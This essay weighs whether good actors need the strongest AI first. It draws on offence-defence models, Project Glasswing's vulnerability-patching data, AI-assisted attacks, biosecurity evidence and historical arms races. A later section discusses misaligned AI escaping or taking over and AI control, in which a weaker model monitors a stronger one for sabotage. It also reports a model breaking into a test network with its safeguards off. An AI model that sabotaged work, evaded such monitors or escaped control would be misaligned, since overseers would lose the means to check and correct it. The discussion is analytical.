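Governments and companies that want to lead in AI often argue that somebody will eventually use AI to break into computer networks or make weapons, so good actors need the strongest AI first to protect everyone else. Anthropic gave this reason for Project Glasswing, its programme to secure important software before attackers have equally capable models. In the earlier test, a careful winner that can protect outsiders has a lower *c*, which widens the gap between *r* and *c*. But good intentions and better tools may not be enough, because some attacks are much easier to carry out than to stop.

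### What the balance measures

The offence-defence balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending. Analysts can measure it by how much money or time a defender must spend to offset a given effort by an attacker. If defenders must spend $3 million to offset every $1 million that attackers spend, the balance favours attackers.

The political scientist Robert Jervis made the idea central to the study of war in a 1978 article on the security dilemma. The dilemma is that the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states feel less safe. When attacking is easy, every state has more to fear and more reason to strike first. Jervis also argued that if states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, a state can protect itself without alarming its neighbours. A general-purpose AI model, unlike a fortress, isn't clearly one or the other.

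Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when both sides increase their spending in the same proportion. Suppose a country can afford to wall off only half its border. The wall gives little protection because invaders will go round it. If both sides double their spending, the wall covers the whole border, and the defender is far better off even though the attacker's army has also doubled.

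They found the same pattern in software. A zero-day is a flaw that an attacker knows about and the software's defenders do not. Let a program contain *N* flaws, of which the attacker finds *A* and the defenders find *D*, each at random. The defenders have missed a share (*N* − *D*)/*N* of the flaws the attacker found, so the expected number of zero-days is

*A*(*N* − *D*)/*N*

When few people are searching, attackers and defenders rarely find the same flaws, so more searching by both gives the attacker more zero-days. But the defenders find nearly everything the attacker does once both sides search thoroughly. With 100 flaws and equal effort, the attacker has the most zero-days when each side finds half of the flaws.

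Garfinkel and Dafoe's model treats a flaw as closed once the defenders find it. In practice someone has to repair it too. If defenders repair only a share *f* of what they find, the attacker can use *A*(*N* − *fD*)/*N* flaws, and the result changes a great deal:

| Flaws each side finds, out of 100 | Usable by the attacker if defenders repair all they find | Usable if they repair a quarter |
|---|---|---|
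| 10 | 9 | 10 |
| 50 | 25 | 44 |
| 90 | 9 | 70 |
| 100 | 0 | 75 |

When *f* is below one half, there is no turning point, and more searching by both sides always helps the attacker. In this model, AI that finds flaws therefore favours defenders only if they can repair most of those flaws.

Defenders also have to find and fix flaws faster than developers add them in new code. The two sides may find many of the same flaws, which helps defenders. This is more likely if both use similar AI models than if they rely on people with different habits, so defenders gain a good deal from using a model before attackers have it.

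More investment does not always end up favouring defence. In a simple model of missile attacks that Garfinkel and Dafoe discuss, each defensive missile has a fixed chance of stopping the attacking missile it is aimed at. If that chance is 90%, an average of one missile gets through when each side fires ten, and ten get through when each side fires a hundred. Garfinkel and Dafoe left pathogens to future work.

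### Software flaws and pathogens

Whether it is safe to publish a dangerous discovery depends partly on how easily defenders can use it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, explain why computer security researchers usually publish the flaws they find, after giving the software's maker time to respond. Attackers could often have found the flaw themselves, and the maker can often write a patch within weeks. The patch removes the problem completely, and many computers install it automatically.

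Biological knowledge often lacks these advantages. Scientists still have no vaccine for HIV after decades of work, so publishing how to make a similarly difficult virus would help attackers but give defenders little they could use. Some mechanical flaws are also expensive to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The only complete solution was to change the locks and give up the convenience of a master key.

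Shevlane and Dafoe think a publication is most useful to attackers who are skilled enough to apply a discovery but could not have made it themselves. AI probably enlarges this group, because a chatbot can explain a paper to someone who would not have understood it alone. They also reject a scientific version of the replaceability argument, in which researchers excuse a dangerous publication by saying that another group will soon publish the same result. They think researchers should instead ask what they would want everyone in their field to do.

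### The value of a head start

Suppose a careful developer builds a model that can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software. It gives the model to defenders 16 weeks before attackers have anything as good. The defenders find 200 flaws a week, but developers can repair only 40 a week, and users take another four weeks to install each patch. With *R* for repairs a week, *H* for the head start and *L* for the installation time, the number of flaws closed in time is

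*R*(*H* − *L*) = 40 × 12 = 480

The other 520 are still open when the attackers get their model. The table shows the effect of changing one number at a time:

| Change | Flaws closed in time | Flaws still open |
|---|---|---|
| None | 480 | 520 |
| Defenders find flaws twice as fast | 480 | 520 |
| Users install patches in two weeks | 560 | 440 |
| The head start is four weeks longer | 640 | 360 |
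| Developers repair flaws twice as fast | 960 | 40 |

A better tool for finding flaws does not help here, because defenders already find flaws faster than anyone can repair them. Four more weeks of lead would let defenders fix another 160 flaws, a third of the gain from faster repair. The time it takes to install patches also matters more than the formula suggests, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to work out what a patch fixed.

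If a careless developer had been first and had released the model to everyone immediately, all 1,000 flaws would have been open to attack. Having a careful developer first lets defenders close 480 of them in time, so this example favours the preemption argument. But building the model sooner doesn't necessarily lengthen the head start. If the careful developer finishes a month early and its rivals hurry to do the same, defenders still get 16 weeks, but they have one month less to prepare beforehand. The developer could lengthen the head start without racing by giving defenders the model as soon as it works and by protecting the weights from theft.

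### What defenders did with Claude Mythos

Anthropic tried this in 2026. Constantin reports that it held back its Mythos models from February to June, when only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them. Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing on 7 April with eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Most of the partners' work therefore came in the last two of the four months.

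Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and about 50 partners found flaws quickly, with more than 10,000 serious ones by 22 May. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions before with an earlier Claude model. Anthropic also found one in wolfSSL, a security library that billions of devices use. It would have let an attacker create a fake bank website that looked genuine to the user.

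Repair was much slower for open-source software, which anyone can use and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 of these projects and reported how far the serious flaws had got:

| Stage by 22 May | Serious flaws |
|---|---|
| The model's own estimate of how many it had found | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers, some of them unchecked | 530 |
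| Patched | 75 |

The maintainers had patched 14% of the serious flaws they knew about. Across all severities, the share was only 6% (97 of 1,596), according to the dashboard quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

These figures make the programme look worse than it was. Anthropic had reported many of the flaws only recently, and the industry normally allows 90 days before publishing them. Anthropic also thought it had missed some patches released without an announcement. But it accepted that there were too few people to fix the flaws and that its reports added to their work.

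Outsiders could not easily check the figures either. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) objected that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding the details. Anthropic had good reason to withhold them, because details of unpatched flaws would help attackers. The security company VulnCheck later found a discrepancy that is harder to excuse. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched findings, but its detailed list included only 202.

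Companies could change their own code without waiting for volunteers, and they repaired it much faster. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security product patched over 2,100 flaws using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that was already on sale. The comparison is rough, since Anthropic did not say how serious those flaws were, but it suggests that defenders could have done much of this work without a frontier model. In August, Anthropic made Mythos 5 available in the same product and announced a $35 million fund for open-source security (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026).

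The head start lasted somewhat longer than the four months, because the public version had safeguards that attackers would have to get round. In October, Anthropic said that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting flaws. That was about eight months after Anthropic first had Mythos and six months after the partners began.

### The rise in attacks since September

At first, defenders seemed to benefit more from AI than attackers did. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported on 22 September that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates and that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

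The attackers mostly did not need the best models. They combined free software written to test a network's defences with cheap open models, or with commercial models they bought access to through illegal resellers. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The attacker chose the target and asked an AI to find a way in, without saying how. Within 90 minutes the AI had found a flaw and exploited it. An analyst at the security company CrowdStrike said dozens of groups now hand such decisions to AI, often using older models with weak safeguards.

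The attacks the NCSC described exploited no new weaknesses. The agency said that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen, and that defenders could notice the attacks, though future tools might be harder to detect. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes its warning that AI can find in minutes a forgotten key that would once have gone unnoticed for years.

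This is encouraging about what defenders can do, but it's weak support for racing. The victims lacked passkeys, up-to-date software or someone to watch the network, rather than a frontier model. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that Garfinkel and Dafoe's favourable result depends on companies investing in defence. A hospital that has not installed last year's patches gains nothing when Anthropic's partners find a thousand new flaws. It would be safer if attackers had access to fewer cheap, capable models, but a race between developers tends to increase the supply.

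Recommended security practices may also protect organisations less well in future. The British government's AI Security Institute built Zero Energy, a simulated company network that followed many of these practices and had no deliberately planted way in. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards switched off, broke in on all twelve attempts, at a median cost of $168. GPT-5.6 Sol, released a few months earlier, failed every time.

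The network had no security staff who could respond, and a mistake in the setup gave the models more access than the institute intended. The NCSC said the result did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But it thought the latest models could perhaps break into some British company networks, and it expected open models to reach a similar level during 2027.

### Why defenders can't simply automate

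The NCSC now wants organisations to patch internet-connected systems within hours. Open-source maintainers were taking two weeks to write a patch for a serious flaw, and their users then had to install it. AI could speed up both steps, but Dave Chismon, the agency's chief technology officer for architecture, thinks it currently helps attackers more.

An attacker's program gets a clear signal when it succeeds, and failure usually does the attacker little harm. A defender often can't tell whether an action worked, and has to act on the live systems it is trying to protect. A bad patch can shut down a company's network as thoroughly as an attack would. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each risky action and take responsibility for it, which limits how fast defenders can act.

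Hurried patching had caused trouble before the NCSC's November warning. The Associated Press reported that the American director of national intelligence blamed an outage at the National Security Agency on the rush to patch flaws AI had found. Several companies also had outages that week, but they and the government said there was no evidence that the failures were linked. Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage.

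How quickly a company should install a security patch depends on how likely an attack is. Suppose installing a patch immediately has a 0.5% chance of causing an outage, and two weeks of testing cuts this to 0.1%. If an attack would do as much damage as an outage, the company should skip the tests only when the chance of an attack through the unpatched flaw during those two weeks is above 0.4%. AI that is better at attacking gives companies more reason to skip testing, so it can cause outages even at companies that nobody attacks.

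### Biology

A developer that is first to build an AI with expert knowledge of biology can't protect the world from a new disease as quickly as it could patch software. Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine on 13 January 2020, about two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. The United States authorised the vaccine 340 days later, after trials and while factories were still increasing production. An AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have shortened the time from genome to authorisation by less than 1%. Production and distribution then took much longer. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose of any COVID-19 vaccine.

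AI could speed up some of the other steps, for instance by predicting which vaccines will fail in trials. But a defender also has to know which disease to prepare for. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) warns that even a very capable model of proteins may not easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a weaker one. In that case, a lead in AI would do little to help a careful developer protect anyone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it.

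Evidence on how much AI helps attackers is mixed. In 2025, researchers led by the nonprofit SecureBio gave OpenAI's o3 model difficult questions about practical virology. It scored 44%, compared with 22% for expert virologists answering questions in their own specialities. The same year, Anthropic asked people to write plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those who used Claude Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet.

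Laboratory work gave a different result. The research group Active Site gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks similar to those needed to make a virus. About 5% of those with AI models and 7% of those with only the internet completed the core tasks, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. The trial shows that AI knowledge did not easily turn into practical skill with models from mid-2025, but current models are much stronger, so it cannot show that this is still true. Amodei also says that Anthropic has seen and blocked possible attempts to use its models for biological weapons.

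The need for physical work also slows attackers and gives defenders places to stop them. Most people who want to build a virus have to order DNA from a company, and many of these companies check orders for dangerous sequences. In 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers showed that AI could redesign toxic proteins so that the screening software often missed them. Before publishing, they worked with the software's makers on a fix, and the improved programs caught about 97% of the redesigned proteins most likely to work. In this case, a careful team with good AI gave biology something like a software patch. It worked because defenders could update a few programs, but it protects only against people who order from companies that screen.

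Masks, air filters and wastewater monitoring work against many diseases, including ones nobody has identified yet. Governments could buy more of all three today. Progress on them depends mainly on money and factories, which a faster race to build AI would not supply.

### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin proposed speeding up defensive technologies in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He called this defensive acceleration, or "d/acc", to distinguish it from the movement to speed up all technology. His examples include air filtering, vaccines, more secure software and tools that help people judge what they read online. He prefers defences that don't put one company or government in charge of protecting everyone, partly because a protector with enough power could itself become a threat.

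The programme applies differential technological development to defence and does not require frontier AI to go faster. In a January 2025 follow-up, Buterin suggested that governments might need a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two at a critical time. He meant this as a stronger measure if making companies legally liable for harm proved insufficient.

The main objection is that nobody can sort general-purpose models into defensive and offensive ones. Anthropic describes Mythos as a general-purpose model, and attackers need the same skill it uses to find flaws for defenders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes this point about flaw-finding tools in general, and warns that work on defence may speed up offence. The overlap can also help defenders. The Belfer Center's *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* argues that armed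 forces can maintain their offensive skills by working on defence, because the skills are similar.

The objection is strong against calling a larger general model a defensive technology, but weaker against distinguishing between defensive and offensive uses. A developer can let defenders use a model first, as Anthropic did, and a government can pay for repairs. Neither can control a model once its weights are public, and the illegal resellers get around access controls even when the weights are private. Single-purpose technologies such as air filters avoid much of the problem because they have little use in an attack.

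Some defensive projects don't need a stronger model than the ones already available. Companies patched 2,100 flaws with a public model, and masks need no AI. Someone can therefore support a large programme of defensive acceleration while wanting frontier development to slow down. Defensive work is a reason to speed up frontier development only where the defence depends on capabilities that no existing model has.

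### Defence against misaligned AI

Some people hope that well-behaved AIs will protect the world from badly behaved ones. This assumes that a careful company's own AI is aligned. If a careless company's misaligned AI escapes and there is a 20% chance that the careful company's AI has the same fault, the defence fails at least 20% of the time, however capable the defender is. The chance could be much higher if the companies copy each other's training methods. Being first does not reduce this risk, and hurrying may increase it.

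Some defences work whether or not an AI is aligned. In most of the 2026 break-ins during tests, the models used basic methods such as reusing exposed passwords and keys. Ordinary security would have stopped much of this. The swarm that Amodei fears could take over the internet would also need many vulnerable computers, so each repaired flaw removes an opportunity for rogue AIs as well as for criminals.

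Researchers at Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety laboratory, proposed another such defence in 2023. They had a trusted, weaker model check code written by an untrusted, stronger one, and sent the most suspicious code to people for review. This method, called AI control, doesn't require the stronger model to be aligned, but the weaker model has to understand enough of the stronger one's work to notice sabotage. That gets harder as the gap in capability between them grows, which is a reason to increase capabilities in small steps.

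Using AI for defence creates a new danger if the AI isn't aligned. Britain is building Cyber Shield, a system meant to use AI agents to find and fix weaknesses across government networks and essential services. Agents with enough access to repair those networks could also do great damage to them. Chismon considers safe autonomous defence an unsolved problem, but he was discussing agents that make honest mistakes, and an agent that pursued its own aims would be more dangerous.

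### Threats that a careful winner could stop

The claim that good actors need strong AI first is true of some threats and false of others:

| Threat | Would a few months' head start protect people? | What limits the protection |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown flaws in software that someone maintains | Yes, often | How fast people repair flaws and install patches |
| Known weaknesses in neglected systems | Very little | Money and attention from the systems' owners |
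| Engineered diseases | Little, except where screening software can stop them | Trials, factories and protective equipment |
| Misaligned AI | Only in part, unless the defender's own AI is aligned | Progress on alignment and ordinary computer security |

Even for the first threat, a company that wants to race has to show that its rival would not give defenders the same head start. OpenAI began a special access programme for vetted security professionals in February 2026, two months before Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. If OpenAI had built a model like Mythos first, defenders might have received much the same benefit. Defenders would have lost most of that benefit if the first such model had come from a developer that published its weights immediately. The head start is therefore a better reason to stay ahead of such developers than to race OpenAI.

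## What past technology races show

A head start protects people only if a dangerous rival is close behind, and people who hurried to stay ahead have sometimes been badly wrong about that. Belfield (2022), in *Are you really in a race?*, warned people worried about AI that brilliant and well-meaning scientists had made this mistake twice, with the atomic bomb in the 1940s and with long-range missiles in the 1950s. Both times they helped speed up the weapon's development to beat an enemy that was hardly trying. But some rivals do race. The Soviet Union was already working on a hydrogen bomb when the United States decided to build one, and in 1998 a private company set out to sequence the human genome before a public project could.

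### The Manhattan Project

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret for six years. After chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in December 1938, he feared that Hitler would get a bomb, and he helped draft a warning to President Roosevelt. Einstein signed the warning, *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt* (1939), which asked for money "to speed up the experimental work". The evidence about Germany was thin. Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized, and the son of a senior German official had ties to a Berlin institute that was repeating American experiments.

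The fear was still reasonable. According to the Department of Energy's *Atomic Rivals and the ALSOS Mission*, the German War Office was backing uranium research months before Roosevelt read the letter. In 1940 the physicist Werner Heisenberg was running reactor experiments in Berlin comparable to those at Columbia University. Roosevelt approved an atomic programme in October 1941, and the Manhattan Project formally began in August 1942.

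By then Germany had dropped out. In June 1942 its armaments minister, Albert Speer, accepted that a bomb was hopeless and backed the V-2 rocket instead, according to *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026). The electricity for one American uranium plant cost about as much as Germany's entire wartime nuclear programme. Popp, de Klerk and Reed argue that Germany never started a bomb project, because nobody there worked out how a bomb would function. Two refugee physicists in Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, had done that in a few days in 1940. The historian Mark Walker thinks the German scientists did try, in that they made as much progress as they could with what they had. Neither side believes that Germany made the huge industrial effort a bomb required.

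Germany was not building a bomb, so American speed did not prevent one. Even if Germany had been building one, speed might not have helped much. Popp and colleagues think Germany had a small chance of making a few plutonium bombs if it had started by about mid-1940. To change the course of the war, it would have needed them by the end of 1944 at the latest. The first American test was in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. If Germany had kept to that timetable, it would have won the race by at least six months, and the American project could at best have allowed the Allies to retaliate. Someone who took Szilard's fear seriously could conclude that the United States should have moved faster, since more than two years passed between the letter and Roosevelt's decision.

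Other measures hindered Germany without speeding up American work. In 1941 a German physicist wrongly ruled out graphite for use in reactors. Szilard had persuaded American scientists to keep their results secret, so the Germans could not find the mistake by reading journals. The Germans then depended on heavy water from a plant in Norway, which saboteurs and bombers attacked. Like export controls on chips, such measures lengthen a lead by slowing the rival.

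Allied scientists had some evidence that Germany was not racing. German journals published about 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war, many by the people any bomb project would have needed. Peierls read German publications for the British in the first years of the war and concluded that Germany had "no crash program". In March 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the Los Alamos laboratory, noticed a German paper that suggested ignorance of a point decisive for the whole American programme, but he warned that the Germans might be feigning it. No careful intelligence officer could have relied on such clues alone. Better evidence came from the Alsos mission, a team that followed the Allied armies across Europe looking for German nuclear work. In late November 1944 it found papers in Strasbourg showing that the German programme had not got past research and development. According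 to the Department of Energy, all fear of a German bomb ended in April 1945, when the team captured most of the German uranium.

Correcting the belief hardly changed the project. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, had joined to deter Hitler. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls hearing General Leslie Groves, the project's director, say at dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Late that year, once it was clear that Germany had abandoned the bomb, Rotblat asked to leave. Security officers produced a file accusing him of spying, admitted that it was worthless, and still insisted that he tell nobody why he was leaving. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

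Rotblat later asked colleagues why they had stayed on the bomb project. The most common reason was curiosity about whether the calculations would prove correct. Some hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. Rotblat considered these the scientists with a social conscience, and he thought most of the others were content to let somebody else decide how their work would be used. The project had acquired new purposes and momentum, and its workforce peaked at about 125,000.

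The atomic bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed well over 100,000 people. In *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, Walker argues that without the German threat there would have been no atomic bomb in the summer of 1945 and no nuclear arms race immediately afterwards. Belfield guesses that fear of a German bomb brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade. He suggests that if the Soviet Union had not faced an American bomb until after Stalin's death in 1953, the two countries might have found it easier to agree on international control.

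Being first gave the United States a monopoly on the most powerful weapon in the world, but it did not use the monopoly to stop other countries from building their own. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, almost four years earlier than American experts had expected, according to Houghton, who studied American atomic intelligence. The Soviet program got a great deal of help from spies, including Klaus Fuchs, who had earlier helped Peierls assess the German journals.

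### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. In October it put the first satellite, Sputnik, into orbit. American intelligence agencies expected a rapid build-up. The CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957) predicted up to ten missiles between mid-1958 and mid-1959, 100 about a year after that, and 500 within two or three years of the first ten.

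Daniel Ellsberg was then a young analyst at RAND, which did research for the Air Force. He and his colleagues feared that a few hundred missiles could destroy most American bombers on the ground and leave the country unable to retaliate. He worked seventy-hour weeks, and he did not join RAND's generous pension plan because he doubted he would live to collect it.

The predictions shrank as the evidence improved:

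| When the estimate was made | Soviet ICBM strength |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | 500 by mid-1962 at the latest |
| 1960 | For mid-1961: 50 (Army and Navy), 150 (CIA) or 200 (Air Force) |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers at the time, though the Air Force still said about 50 |
| Later accounts | 4 |

The 1960 figures come from *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), and the September 1961 figures from the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). The count of four appears in Ellsberg's memoir, which Belfield quotes, and in Day's *Of myths and missiles*. Ellsberg put the American force at about forty, so the gap was ten to one in favour of the United States.

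The State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, an estimate from August 1960, acknowledges that its analysts had no direct evidence of how fast the Soviet Union was building missiles and could not positively identify a single operational launch site. They filled the gap by reasoning about what Soviet planners would want. The head of Army intelligence objected that finding nothing was itself evidence, and that ignoring it led to "unrealistic over-estimation".

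The strength of his objection depends on how thoroughly the Americans had searched. Suppose an analyst thinks a large missile force and a small one are equally likely. If a search would miss every site 20% of the time when the force is large and 90% of the time when it is small, finding nothing should lower the chance of a large force from 50% to 18%. If the search covers so little ground that those figures are 80% and 95%, the chance falls only to 46%. American coverage was poor until spy satellites began returning photographs in August 1960. By September 1961, it included more than half of the areas where missiles were most likely to be.

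Several groups also had reasons to believe in the gap. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* points out that the Air Force, whose estimates were the highest, gained when the threat looked bigger, and that John F. Kennedy used the gap in his 1960 presidential campaign. The early estimates described what the Soviet Union could build, and people compared them with what the United States planned to build. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories turned out missiles "like sausages". He told his son that the real number of missiles mattered less than Americans' belief in Soviet power.

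Ellsberg concluded from the Soviet Union's four ICBMs that it could not be pursuing world conquest as Hitler had. A government bent on conquest, he reasoned, would have made a crash effort to build missiles in the few years when a surprise attack might have worked. The September 1961 estimate gave a more mundane explanation, that the first Soviet ICBM was too cumbersome to deploy in numbers and the leadership was waiting for a better one. It still projected 75 to 125 ICBM launchers by mid-1963, and it counted 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within reach of Europe. The lack of ICBMs was good evidence that nobody in Moscow had been preparing a surprise attack on America, but weaker evidence about what Soviet leaders wanted in the long run.

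The Soviet successes of 1957 raised fears of a missile gap and led the US government to start or speed up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once, Bird and Bird report in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*. Belfield thinks the rush brought the build-up of ICBMs forward by around five years. A 2022 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists criticises the rush for also hastening the present situation, in which a president warned of an attack would have to choose a response within minutes.

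Bird and Bird say that after the correction, the government had a sounder basis for deciding which weapons to buy. It kept buying them, and by 1967 the United States had more than 1,000 ICBMs. In October 1961, just after Khrushchev had withdrawn an ultimatum over Berlin, a senior defence official said publicly that America was far ahead. Belfield suggests that humiliating Khrushchev in this way may have contributed to the Cuban missile crisis a year later.

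### Belfield's warning about AI

Belfield fears that people who worry about AI will repeat the experience of Szilard and Ellsberg. They might come to believe in an "AGI gap", meaning that a dangerous rival has a real chance, say more than 10%, of building AGI first. They would then call for a national sprint and join it. If the rival was not racing, they would have needlessly sped up the technology they feared.

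He recommends checking that there is a race before joining one, for example by tracking a rival's computing power, its spending, and whether its best researchers have stopped publishing. Suppose, as an invented example, that there is a 30% chance that a rival is sprinting. Sprinting in response lowers the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points if the rival is sprinting, and raises it by four if it is not. Sprinting without checking then lowers the risk by only 0.2 points on average. Checking first, and sprinting only if the rival is, lowers it by three points on average. Even if the time spent checking halved the benefit of a necessary sprint, the risk would still fall by 1.5 points.

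Belfield also distrusts secrecy. Officials kept Rotblat's reasons from his colleagues, and they classified the estimate that disproved the missile gap higher than Top Secret. Ellsberg came to think that his security clearances had been his "undoing", because access to secret estimates made a false threat feel like privileged knowledge. Belfield sees the same urgency, sense of special insight and neglect of pensions among people who work on AI risk.

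Belfield's remaining advice is that experts should not give up their power too easily. One reader found this odd, because Szilard had used his power very effectively for a mistaken cause. Belfield replied that scientists can refuse to join calls for a race, and can leave when they learn that there isn't one. Rotblat's case shows that scientists rarely leave in that situation.

Another reader accused Belfield of judging with hindsight, because in 1939 nobody could rule out a German bomb, and a Nazi monopoly would have been so terrible that even a small chance of it justified a great effort. Belfield agrees that the scientists were arguably right to start, given what they knew. His case against continuing after 1944 is much stronger.

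### The hydrogen bomb

A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic explosion to fuse light atoms, and its power has no fixed upper limit. After the Soviet atomic test of August 1949, the physicist Edward Teller and others called for a crash programme to build one. The Atomic Energy Commission consulted its General Advisory Committee, which Oppenheimer chaired. All eight members who attended its October meeting opposed the programme, though they thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of success within five years.

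Six of them wrote that the bomb might become "a weapon of genocide" and that the United States could set an example by refusing to build it. They did not expect an American bomb to deter the Soviet Union from building its own. If the Soviet Union built one and used it, the six argued, the large American stock of atomic bombs would be an adequate reply. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". They wanted to invite other countries to give it up as well, and thought American instruments would probably detect a foreign test. Their proposal is close to the conditional pause that Irving recommends for AI companies.

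Truman decided to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb in January 1950, after his advisers told him, correctly, that the Soviet Union could build one. A Soviet group had started working on a design in 1948, and the physicist Andrei Sakharov soon joined it. The United States tested a device about 700 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a much smaller bomb that used some fusion in August 1953, and a bomb comparable in design to the American device in November 1955.

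Historians still argue over whether the Soviet Union would have held off on building a hydrogen bomb if the United States had done the same. Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that nothing could have dissuaded Stalin, who would have seen an American halt as a trick or a sign of weakness. David Holloway, who wrote the standard history of the Soviet bomb, also doubts that Stalin would have held back. McGeorge Bundy, later Kennedy's national security adviser, thought the United States had missed a chance by not proposing a ban on hydrogen bomb tests before it conducted its own in 1952. Stalin died four months after that test, and nobody knows how his successors would have responded to an offer made while neither country had the weapon.

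Herbert York, the first director of the laboratory Teller helped found, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that waiting would have been safe even if Stalin had carried on. A Soviet test would have alerted the Americans, who could have built their own hydrogen bomb soon afterwards. Meanwhile, they had more than 1,000 atomic bombs by 1953, roughly ten times as many as the Soviet Union. The sceptics have the better evidence about Stalin, but York's argument holds even if he would have carried on, provided that a short Soviet lead would have been harmless. The American stockpile makes that plausible. The argument would not apply to AI if a short lead there were decisive.

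Moving fast let the United States build the atomic bomb before the Soviet Union, but it did not stop the Soviet Union from building one too. The speed also harmed people. In March 1954, an American test caused an explosion about two and a half times as large as expected because the designers had misjudged how one form of lithium would behave. Fallout sickened people in the Marshall Islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one crew member died.

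The belief was true, so it was never corrected. Instead, opponents of the hydrogen bomb changed their position. After Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a workable design in 1951, Oppenheimer considered it so "technically sweet" that he no longer argued against building it. Fermi, who had also opposed the bomb, helped with the work.

### Biological weapons

In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the destruction of the American stockpile. His advisers considered the weapons unreliable in war, unnecessary for a country with nuclear weapons, and cheap enough for poorer enemies to copy. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them. The Soviet Union then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of workers.

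The Soviet Union was the side that accelerated, at least partly because its officials thought the Americans were ahead in genetics and wrongly assumed they were cheating. The American government may have encouraged this assumption. Raymond Garthoff, a former diplomat, wrote in 2000 that the FBI had used double agents to feed Moscow reports of a secret American programme. Soviet biologists who wanted money for genetic research also had reason to stress the threat.

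The United States had no germ weapons, so the Soviet Union's speed in building its own prevented no attack. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet belief that the United States had germ weapons lasted until December 1991, when Soviet officials toured former American weapons sites and found none. One of them, Ken Alibek, a senior manager of the Soviet programme, concluded that his government had been wrong and moved to the United States the next year. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, admitted that the programme existed and ordered it to end, but Western governments continued to doubt that all of it had stopped.

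People on both sides of the argument about AI can use this case. The Soviet Union was racing against a rival that had quit, which is Belfield's point. But American restraint did not lead the Soviets to hold back, which is the usual objection to a unilateral pause. The treaty had no inspections, so neither government could see what the other was doing, and the Americans learned the scale of the Soviet effort only when a scientist defected to Britain in 1989. Nixon's decision nevertheless did his country little harm, because the weapons he gave up were not decisive.

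### The Human Genome Project

The most encouraging example for supporters of speed, also from biology, is the race to read the whole human DNA sequence. The publicly funded Human Genome Project put new data online within a day, and in May 1998 it expected to finish in 2005. That month, the biologist Craig Venter announced a company, soon named Celera, that would do the job in three years and sell access to the results.

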